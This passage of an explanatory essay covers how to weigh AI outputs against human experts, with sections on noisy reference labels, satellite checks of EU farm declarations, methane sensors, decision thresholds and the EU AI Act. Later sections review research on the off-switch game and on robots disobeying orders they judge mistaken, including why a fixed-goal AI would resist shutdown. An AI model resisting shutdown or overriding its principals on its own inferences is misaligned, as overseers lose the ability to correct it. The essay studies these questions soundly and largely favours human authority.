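The sensitivity and specificity here belong to the reference labels, not to the map. The table assumes that the two are equal.

| True share of the class | Accuracy of the labels | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 86% | 14.7% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 20.3% |

The second row is an example from Foody's *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), and Tyukavina and colleagues use the third to illustrate an extreme case.

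A perfect map would score badly against the labels in the first row. It would show the 100 real clearings, but the interpreters would have recorded 590, only 95 of them on the map, so its sensitivity would appear to be 16%. An overseer would read that experts had found 495 clearings that the AI had missed, when all 495 were the experts' mistakes. The ten missed clearings in the earlier sample of 500 may also be the interpreters' mistakes, because wrongly seeing clearing at 2% of intact points would be enough to produce ten.

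A majority vote reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With three independent interpreters who are each 90% accurate, a class that covers 1% of the land still appears to cover 3.7%.

If the overseer knows the labels' error rates, they can reverse the formula to recover the true share. But the answer is very sensitive to those rates. In the first example, an apparent share of 5.9% gives the correct 1% if the specificity is 95%. Assuming a specificity of 95.5% would instead give about 1.5%, and assuming 94.5% would give about 0.5%.

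A small set of very accurate labels can be more useful than a much larger set of less accurate ones. Tyukavina and colleagues report that 100 reference points with 99% accuracy gave a better estimate of a map's accuracy than 10,000 points with 95% accuracy, because a larger sample doesn't remove the bias from wrong labels.

The direction of the bias depends on whether the interpreters and the program make mistakes in the same places. In Foody's *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data*, a 10% error in the reference labels caused a map's sensitivity to be understated by 18.5% when the errors were independent, and overstated by 12.3% when they were correlated. Interpreters who read much the same images as the program are likely to share its errors, which makes it look more accurate than it is. People who visit the site tend to make different errors,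 so comparing the program with their notes can make it look less accurate.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

Latent class models are an alternative when no set of labels is good enough to serve as the truth. They treat the true class of each point as unknown and estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among several judges.

A simple version assumes that each judge is equally accurate on cleared and intact points, and that errors are independent. Two judges with accuracies *a* and *b* then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

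**agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)**

This can be rearranged as:

**(2a − 1) × (2b − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1**

Three judges provide three of these equations, which is enough to find all three accuracies without knowing the correct label for any point. Suppose judges A and B agree on 82% of points, and judge C agrees with each of them on 74%. If all three do better than guessing, A and B must each be 90% accurate and C must be 80% accurate.

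The full model estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity and how common the class is, which makes seven unknowns with three judges. The judges' yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent facts, just enough for a solution. With two judges there are five unknowns and only three facts. As a result, when Xing and colleagues used pairs of interpreters, repeated runs of the model gave different areas that fitted the data equally well.

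The software starts with rough values for the judges' accuracies and uses them to calculate the probability that each point belongs to the class. It then re-estimates the accuracies from those probabilities and repeats the process until the numbers settle. Xing and colleagues ran it from 100 random starting points each time, because a single run can end at a poor solution.

The equations are reliable only if the judges' errors are independent. Suppose A is a program and B is a person who reads the same images, while C visits the sites. A and B are still 90% accurate and C 80%, but A and B now share many of their mistakes and agree on 92% of points. The equations would then put A and B at 96% and C at 76%. They count agreement due to shared errors as accuracy, which raises the estimates for A and B and lowers the estimate for C, the only judge whose evidence is independent. More complex models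 allow for correlated errors, but they have more unknowns to estimate.

Xing and colleagues compared the simpler model with plain averaging, using seven professionals who had each labelled the same 300 pixels near Puget Sound in Washington State. The methods differed most for wetland and three kinds of change, all rare. The model usually gave larger areas for these classes than averaging did, and the gap widened as the researchers added interpreters. The model's estimates also varied more with the choice of interpreters.

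Nobody knew the true areas, so the study can't show which method was closer. Averaging assumes that wrongly included and wrongly omitted pixels cancel out, which is unlikely for a rare class. An overseer could run both methods and treat a large gap between their estimates as a reason to collect better evidence.

### What a field visit adds

Field visits matter most when satellite images can't show the answer. People can usually tell cropland from other land in a sharp image, but they often can't tell one crop from another.

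The EU's land survey, LUCAS, collected data on 337,854 points in 2018, some from visits and some from photographs. The standard observation covers a circle with a radius of 1.5 metres, while a pixel on the EU's 2018 crop map is 10 metres wide. A surveyor standing on a strip of grass and a program that labels the surrounding pixel as wheat may therefore both be correct. To avoid such mismatches, the map's makers tested it only on points that surveyors had visited, in parcels of at least 0.1 hectares with uniform land cover. The map was 76% accurate on the 87,853 points that qualified. It correctly labelled 78% of the common wheat, but only half of what it labelled as common wheat actually was. Accuracy in small or mixed fields is probably lower, since the test excluded them.

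A surveyor also sees a field only on the day of the visit, and one who arrives after the harvest may see bare soil where the satellite recorded maize all summer. Surveyors who choose their own stops tend to stay near roads and towns, so their observations don't represent the whole region.

Even a well-tested map can be unreliable for a particular place. *Accuracy Assessment of the Global Forest Cover Map for the Year 2020* (Colditz, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2025) describes a map that the European Commission made to support its law against importing goods linked to deforestation. The map was 91% accurate when checked against expert labels for 21,752 sample locations. But 18% of the area it showed as forest was not forest, and errors clustered in open dry forests, such as those in eastern Brazil. The map is not legally binding, and a coffee grower in that region would have good reason to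 ask for local evidence before anyone relied on it.

### Farm payments in the European Union

EU farmers declare what they grow on each parcel of land, and national agencies use these declarations to calculate subsidies. Inspectors can visit only a small fraction of the parcels, but satellites pass over all of them throughout the season.

In *Technical guidance on the decision to go for substitution of OTSC by monitoring*, Devos, Lemoine and colleagues (2018) say that satellite checks can replace on-the-spot checks (OTSC) only if the agency's land register has the correct eligible area, land cover type and outline for each parcel. If an outline is wrong, a program can identify the crop correctly and still compare it with the declaration for a different field. Devos and colleagues warn that a systematic error of more than 2% in the total eligible area would make the whole system unreliable.

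The use declared for each parcel determines which signals the satellites should record over the season, such as a drop in greenness after mowing. Agencies often mark a parcel green if the signals clearly confirm the declaration, red if they clearly contradict it, and yellow if the result is inconclusive, perhaps because the parcel is too small or clouds hid it at the wrong time. Under the 2018 rules that introduced this system, an agency had to follow up inconclusive cases. It could ask the farmer for evidence such as geotagged photographs, and it had to visit the field if the claim was still unresolved.

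*Integrating Farmer Declarations with Satellite-Derived Crops Classifications* (Assouline, Loudjani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to sort mismatches between farmers' declarations and satellite crop labels by their likely cause. The team tested it in Burgundy and near Ferrara, in Emilia-Romagna, though the abstract places the Italian study in Lombardy. Declarations and satellite labels agreed for 77% of pixels in a sample of 304 parcels near Ferrara and 90.7% in a sample of 292 in Burgundy. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 92% to 94%, which neither case study supports.

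Their tool first finds the most common crop in a parcel on the satellite map and compares it with the declared crop. It also calculates *purity*, the share of the parcel's pixels with this label. A purity below 60% suggests a mixed crop or interference from neighbouring fields. For doubtful parcels, the researchers plot greenness through the season against the usual curve for the declared crop.

In one part of Burgundy, 41 of 50 declared soybean parcels matched the satellite map. The researchers used those 41 to draw the normal soybean curve and described four of the nine mismatches in detail.

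| Satellite label | Purity | Other evidence | Researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 97.9% | Large parcel; greenness follows soybeans until July, then maize | Probably a wrong declaration or an undeclared change of crop: inspect |
| Dry pulses (such as peas or beans) | 100% | Fields of dry pulses on all sides | Strong case for inspection |
| Potatoes | 100% | Only 0.1 hectares, beside a large potato field | Satellite error |
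| No clear crop | 48.8% | Unexpected rise in greenness in September | Unclear: ask an expert |

The greenness curve makes the maize case fairly convincing, because it shows when the parcel's greenness stopped matching that of soybeans. The case for dry pulses is weaker, because the satellite map correctly labelled only 47.5% of the pixels that Burgundy farmers had declared as dry pulses. The surrounding fields could also have affected the label, as the researchers believe happened with the potatoes.

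High purity adds little evidence in either case. It shows that the program gave the same answer across the parcel, but pixels from one field share the same soil, weather and crop, so they are likely to share the same error. The tiny parcel with the wrong label had a purity of 100%. Near Ferrara, the satellite map labelled 2,637 declared soybean pixels as rapeseed, and 1,245 of them seem to have come from a single parcel. The mismatches may therefore come from only a handful of misread or misdeclared fields.

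Assouline and colleagues report no field visits to the four parcels, so their explanations remain hypotheses. The agency could test the sorting by visiting a random sample from each group. The sample should include some of the 41 matching parcels, because a farmer and a satellite map can both be wrong, and the normal curve depends on those parcels being soybeans.

The farmer and the agency share the burden of proof. The farmer has to make a truthful declaration and may have to support it with photographs. But a satellite mismatch alone doesn't show that the declaration is false, and the agency should rule out known weaknesses of the satellite map before acting on it. Assouline and colleagues say that mismatches caused by these weaknesses, which are common in parcels below 0.5 hectares, should not lead to action against the farmer. Even when the satellite is right, the farmer may have done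 nothing wrong. Devos and colleagues note that farmers could change where they grew a crop after declaring it and did not always have to tell the agency.

### Methane at oil and gas sites

In methane monitoring, an aircraft or drone makes the brief inspection, and ground sensors provide the extended observation. The sensors usually take a reading every minute, but they only measure the concentration of methane in the air around them. To estimate how much a site emits, researchers have to simulate how wind carries gas from each possible source and find the simulation that best fits the readings.

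In *Using continuous methane measurements for inventory development on oil and gas sites*, Daniels, Jia and Hammerling used continuous sensors to check two conflicting snapshot measurements of a site's emissions. The first was 2,860 cubic feet an hour, and the second, taken three minutes later, was zero. The researchers simulated what one sensor would have recorded if a tank had kept emitting at the higher rate. The simulation closely matched the actual readings, so the zero was probably a false negative.

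They then estimated the site's emissions over six months. The snapshot of 2,860 was higher than about 99% of the estimates. It could therefore be correct and still be a very bad guide to the site's normal emissions.

Suppose a site emits 2,860 cubic feet an hour for 1% of the time and 100 for the rest, an average of about 128. Someone who estimated annual emissions from a single snapshot would overestimate them 22-fold if it caught the high rate and underestimate them by 22% if it didn't. As with the ten-second ECGs, one visit at a random time will usually miss the rare event.

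Wang, Daniels and colleagues report in *Multi-scale Methane Measurements at Oil and Gas Facilities* that methane measurements varied widely at many of the 38 American sites they studied. Aircraft measurements at one site ranged from 51 to 1,062 cubic feet an hour, while the operator's official method gave an average of 328. Satellites detected no emissions at any of the sites on days with suitable conditions, probably because they can detect only very large releases. The lack of satellite detections is therefore not evidence against the aircraft measurements.

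Operators calculate their official totals mainly from standard emission rates for each type of equipment. In two of the three gas-producing regions, measured emissions averaged well above these totals (1,081 cubic feet an hour against 201, and 374 against 151). In the third, they averaged less (473 against 546) because one site had an unusually high official figure. An overseer therefore can't assume that a particular operator has underreported just because operators do so on average.

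Continuous records can also show why an official total is wrong. At the site that Daniels and colleagues studied, the operator's calculation did not account for a change of equipment in February 2022. But the sensors' estimates depend on the wind simulation, so an error in the simulation can affect all of them for months. A snapshot that measures the emission rate more directly is a useful check on these estimates.

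Neither study sets a formal burden of proof. Wang and colleagues treat every aircraft and drone measurement as equally valid and average them. Averaging the two conflicting snapshots would give 1,430 cubic feet an hour, half the rate that the sensors supported at that moment and far above the site's usual emissions. It would be fairer for each side to support its own claim. An inspector who wants to turn one snapshot into an annual total should show that the snapshot was typical, and an operator who calls a large reading a rare event should produce the continuous record that shows how rare it was.

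## Who has the final say while the question is open

If a tank may be leaking methane now, someone has to decide today whether to shut it down, even though the inspector and the gas operator can argue for months about how typical a reading was. The right decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do as well as on who is probably right, so an overseer sometimes has good reason to act on the less likely view.

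### When to act on a doubtful alarm

Suppose the AI has raised an alarm that the expert rejects, and *p* is the probability that the alarm is right. An overseer who acts has a 1 − *p* chance of paying the cost of a false alarm. One who does nothing has a chance *p* of paying the cost of a miss. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × C_false alarm is less than *p* × C_miss, which rearranges to:

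**act if p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)**

The net harm of each error is the difference in harm between the wrong choice and the right one. For missed fibrillation, for example, it is the harm from strokes that blood thinners would have prevented, minus the harm from bleeding they would have caused.

When an AI that is right 90% of the time disagrees with an expert who is right 80% of the time, the AI has a 69% chance of being right. If the AI has raised an alarm and a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the overseer should act, because the alarm only needs to have more than a 1/11, or 9%, chance of being right. If a false alarm does ten times as much harm as a miss, that threshold rises to 10/11, or 91%, and the overseer should hold off even though the alarm is probably right.

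When one error is this much worse than the other, a rough estimate of the AI's accuracy is enough. The hospital with 26 past disputes could only place the AI's accuracy in them between 50% and 83%, but that whole range lies between 9% and 91%. More data would matter if the two errors were about equally bad.

How bad each possible mistake would be depends partly on what the people affected care about. A patient who fears a bleed more than a stroke has a higher threshold for taking blood thinners than one who fears a stroke more, and neither the cardiologist nor the AI is an authority on that preference. It is best to judge how bad each mistake would be before reading the two reports, because an overseer who already favours one side can easily adjust those judgments to fit.

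### When another look is worth the wait

The overseer can often also check again before deciding, but a check is useful only if at least one possible result would change the decision.

Suppose the alarm is 69% likely to be right, and a further check detects 90% of true problems and clears 90% of false alarms. If the check's errors are independent of the earlier ones, a positive result raises the probability that the alarm is right to 95%, and a negative result lowers it to 20%.

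| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Best choice without the check | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with it | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Act | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | Act | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 10 | Hold off | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

In the top row, the check is quite accurate but worthless, because even a negative result leaves a 20% chance of a real problem. That is above the 9% threshold, so the overseer would act anyway. In the other rows, the check is worth doing if its drawbacks, including any harm during the wait, total less than the figure in the last column.

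A second ten-second ECG does badly by this standard, because a normal result barely lowers the probability of fibrillation and would almost never change the family doctor's decision. A doctor who would prescribe only above 90% has a little more reason to order one, because the test has about a 1 in 15 chance of detecting the fibrillation.

A temporary step can protect people while the check is under way. Suppose an AI reports that a tank is leaking, and an engineer who has just looked at it disagrees. Closing the plant needlessly would cause a loss of 10, and so would ignoring a real leak. Taking the one tank out of service for a day while a crew tests it would cause a loss of 1, and the test would settle the question. The temporary step has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of a leak is between 10% and 90%, so the overseer doesn't need to decide whom to believe.

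A step is reversible only if its effects can be undone. A doctor can stop prescribing a blood thinner but can't undo a bleed, and two more weeks of monitoring are harmless only if the patient doesn't have a stroke in the meantime. A temporary measure also needs an end date and someone responsible for reviewing it, or it becomes the final decision by default.

### Peer, authority or evidence

Philosophers have proposed that a person who disagrees with an AI could treat it as an *epistemic peer* (a judge as well informed and reliable as oneself), defer to it as a better-informed authority, or count its output as one piece of evidence among others. In David Christensen's standard example of peer disagreement, from 2007, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. If they are equally good at arithmetic, neither has much reason to favour their own answer.

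These positions can lead to different decisions. In the earlier example, the base rate is 50%, the AI is 90% sure that a patient fibrillated, and the cardiologist is 70% sure that the patient did not. A doctor who treats the two as peers and averages their probabilities gets 60%. One who defers to the AI gets 90%, and one who combines their evidence by Bayes' rule gets 79%. With a threshold of 70%, the first doctor would withhold the drugs and the other two would prescribe them.

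Suppose a technician finds that the electrode was loose during every flagged episode, which makes the recording worthless. The doctor who weighs evidence discards the AI's estimate and is left with the cardiologist's 30%. The doctor who simply averages the two estimates would stay at 60%, and the one who simply defers to the AI would stay at 90%. Defenders of these two methods could reasonably reply that the AI is no longer a peer or an authority once its electrode has come loose, but reaching that conclusion requires weighing the evidence first.

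*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) reviews the arguments for deferring to AI. Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor who faces a more accurate AI has an epistemic obligation to adopt its verdict, although they worried that this would conflict with patient-centred care. Grote and Berens considered a dermatologist and an AI who disagree with similar confidence. They thought it reasonable for the dermatologist to defer, since the AI had probably learned from several experts' opinions.

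Pozzi and colleagues object that an AI's output rarely deserves to be treated as an authority in medicine. On one influential definition, an authority is a source whose word gives people reason to set aside their other evidence, but a doctor has to combine the AI's output with facts that the AI lacks. They also argue that claims of AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, but that objection depends on the task and weakens as the systems improve. The AI would still lack those facts even if it had never made an error on the data it received.

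### Kempt and Nagel's second opinion

In 2022 Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" for diagnosis, under which a hospital should get a second opinion from another doctor if an autonomous AI contradicts the doctor in charge. They base the rule more on responsibility than on accuracy. Two doctors can explain their reasons to each other, learn from the exchange and share responsibility for the result, which they think a doctor and an AI cannot do as equals.

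Pozzi and colleagues test this rule on an invented but realistic case. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut has a small blood clot in the lung. An AI that the hospital has used for five years recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The patient is stable and afraid of these drugs after a bad experience, and the doctor prefers to monitor the clot without treating it. Clinical guidelines don't settle the matter. Untreated clots in the lung can kill up to 30% of patients, but small ones may not need treatment, especially in people who bleed easily.

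A second opinion takes time, and such clots need prompt treatment. The second doctor might also recommend something else, such as a drug that dissolves clots, leaving the hospital with three opinions to reconcile. The rule applies only to disagreements, so it doesn't help when the doctor and the AI agree on a wrong answer.

Pozzi and colleagues suggest finding out what the disagreement is about. The AI may lack information about how well the patient looks, or it may weigh past bleeding differently from the doctor. The two may even share an aim, since the AI's dose is meant to prevent another clot and the doctor's caution is meant to prevent a bleed. After considering the AI's recommendation, the doctor might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had proposed at first. The doctor should also tell the patient about the clot and explain how it will be monitored.

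This is good advice on diagnosing a dispute, but a compromise isn't automatically safer. Even a short course risks bleeding for no benefit if the clot is harmless, and it may not be enough if the clot is dangerous.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can suit every disagreement. But leaving everything to discretion has drawbacks too. Most of the bail judges, for example, made overrides that were no better than random. A hospital can require doctors to record both views, name the fact in dispute and ask the patient which harm they fear more, without dictating the treatment.

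Kempt and Nagel's rule would take up a lot of doctors' time if applied to every case. With the accuracies of 90% and 80% used above, 26% of cases would need a second doctor. The rule makes more sense when the patient can safely wait and the second doctor will see the evidence behind the AI's report.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law gives people the power to overrule a high-risk AI but mostly leaves them to decide when to use it. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any situation, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

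Article 14 does not require the overseer to side with the human expert. A family doctor exercises oversight whether they accept the AI's report over the cardiologist's objection or reject it.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers this requirement disproportionate.

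Requiring two confirmations reduces false matches but also rejects more true ones. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and their errors are independent, only 1% of false matches are confirmed, but 19% of true matches are lost. This is worthwhile if wrongly identifying someone is much worse than missing a match. The Act's recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. It also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. If both people have seen the system's answer and tend to accept it, their errors will be correlated and the second confirmation will prevent fewer false matches.

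None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Those products include medical devices, so the later date probably applies to the AI in a heart monitor.

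Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An older heart monitor in a private clinic could remain outside the rules for years.

A person with the legal power to intervene may still be unable to use it well. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A family doctor who can reject the AI's report but sees only a one-page summary has the power but lacks the knowledge. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible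 for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

### Why an AI might leave its off switch alone

Another argument for human authority doesn't depend on people being better judges of the facts. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason.

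In the game, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person, and its goal is to do what is best for that person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot estimates a 69% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 31% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 3.8 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person knows which case it is, the person will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Waiting is then worth 6.9 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The person's choice gives the robot information about what the person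 wants.

The advantage disappears if the robot is certain about the action's value, or if the person makes too many mistakes. In this example, if the person is right with probability *h* whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 10*h* − 3.1. That is more than 3.8 only if *h* is above 69%, so the robot should wait only for someone more reliable than its own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people err mostly when little is at stake, so their mistakes do less harm. Even so, they say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

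Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies would make it defer more but also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows whether the action is good. This is plausible when that depends on the person's own wishes, but much less so when it depends on what a heart did over the past two weeks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the person and the AI each have private information.

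In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether its deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
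| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission but can't say which code it has, the person should agree only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even an assistant with exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without asking. But if the assistant could say which code it had, the person could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2.

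Garber and colleagues prove more generally that one side can decide alone without any loss if it knows everything relevant that the other side knows, or can learn it from the other side. When neither side is in this position, giving the person more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less. Their model assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the two interact only once.

In the heart monitor case, the cardiologist knows about the loose electrode, and the AI has two weeks of recorded signal that no doctor has time to read. The cardiologist can describe the electrode problem in a sentence, so if accuracy were the only concern, it might be easier to tell the AI and let it decide. The reason to keep a person in charge must then be that the AI's goals or its model of the world might be wrong.

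### Disobeying an order that looks mistaken

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that learns a person's preferences from their orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. After enough orders, the robot can work out the person's preferences and recognise which orders were mistakes.

If the person is not perfectly rational and the robot's model is right, a robot that acts on the inferred preferences does better on average than one that always obeys. This advantage comes only from the times it disobeys. In the simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. The more mistakes the person made, the more the robot could eventually gain, but the longer it took to learn.

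The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a household robot has learned over several months that its owner likes rich food. The owner then develops kidney disease and asks for plain rice. If the robot's model covers taste and price but not health, the robot may treat the request as a mistake and cook a rich meal. Another six months of observation would make the robot more confident about taste and price without adding health to the model.

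Milli and colleagues found that a robot with missing features obeyed less than it should, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still gained from its independence. They therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to the action it was ordered to take. With a good model they nearly always should, so if they often don't, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulation, this test protected the robot with missing features and didn't hurt the other robots' performance in the long run. Milli and colleagues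 conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

The threshold formula shows why a small chance of a serious fault can justify this caution. Suppose giving an AI the final say gains 1 unit if its goals and model are sound, and loses 1,000 if they are badly wrong. If people would always catch a serious fault, they should keep the final say when the chance of one is above about 1 in 1,000. If they would catch only one in ten, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100, so poor oversight weakens the case for human authority.

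### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which firmly supports human authority. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft aims to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence and should guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

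One way to secure that control would be to make models accept shutdown even when they calculate that the person is wrong. The off-switch game doesn't support a commitment this strong, because its robot defers only when it expects the person's decision to help. But people most need protection when the model's calculation is faulty, and this commitment would provide it.

### The cost of a routine veto

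The main objection to human authority is that people will use it to reject good advice. In the example where the AI is right 90% of the time and the expert 80%, letting the expert win every dispute leads to ten more mistakes per 100 cases than always following the AI. Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that developers often build these systems to overcome the limits of the very people who end up supervising them.

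Pozzi and colleagues give an example from outside medicine. In 2015, the safety computer of the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the Alton Towers theme park in England, stopped a train because an empty car was stalled on the track ahead. Staff thought the track was clear and overrode the computer, and five people were seriously injured. Pozzi and colleagues add that harm from wrongly overruling medical AI seems to have received little research, so nobody knows how common it is.

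The Smiler's computer had stopped the ride, and people restarted it. The safety argument supports a human power to stop a machine from acting, which is different from a power to dismiss its warnings and carry on. An organisation can let any authorised person halt an AI immediately, but require a second person to check the evidence before anyone overrides a safety stop. It can also let the AI take minor, reversible precautions without permission, and require a person to approve anything permanent.

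People can also keep authority over an AI without deciding every case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who corrects individual outputs from those who monitor results over weeks and can retrain or redesign the system. A hospital could let the AI's reports trigger further monitoring automatically, while doctors set the alarm threshold, audit a sample of cases and withdraw the system if errors increase.

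In the heart monitor case, the AI has only reported a finding. The cardiologist has no action to stop, so the safety argument gives the cardiologist no special right to have the report dismissed. The patient decides about treatment, with the family doctor's advice. The patient might reasonably start treatment if the electrode was sound, or wait for a new recording if it was loose, unless the risk of stroke is too high to delay.
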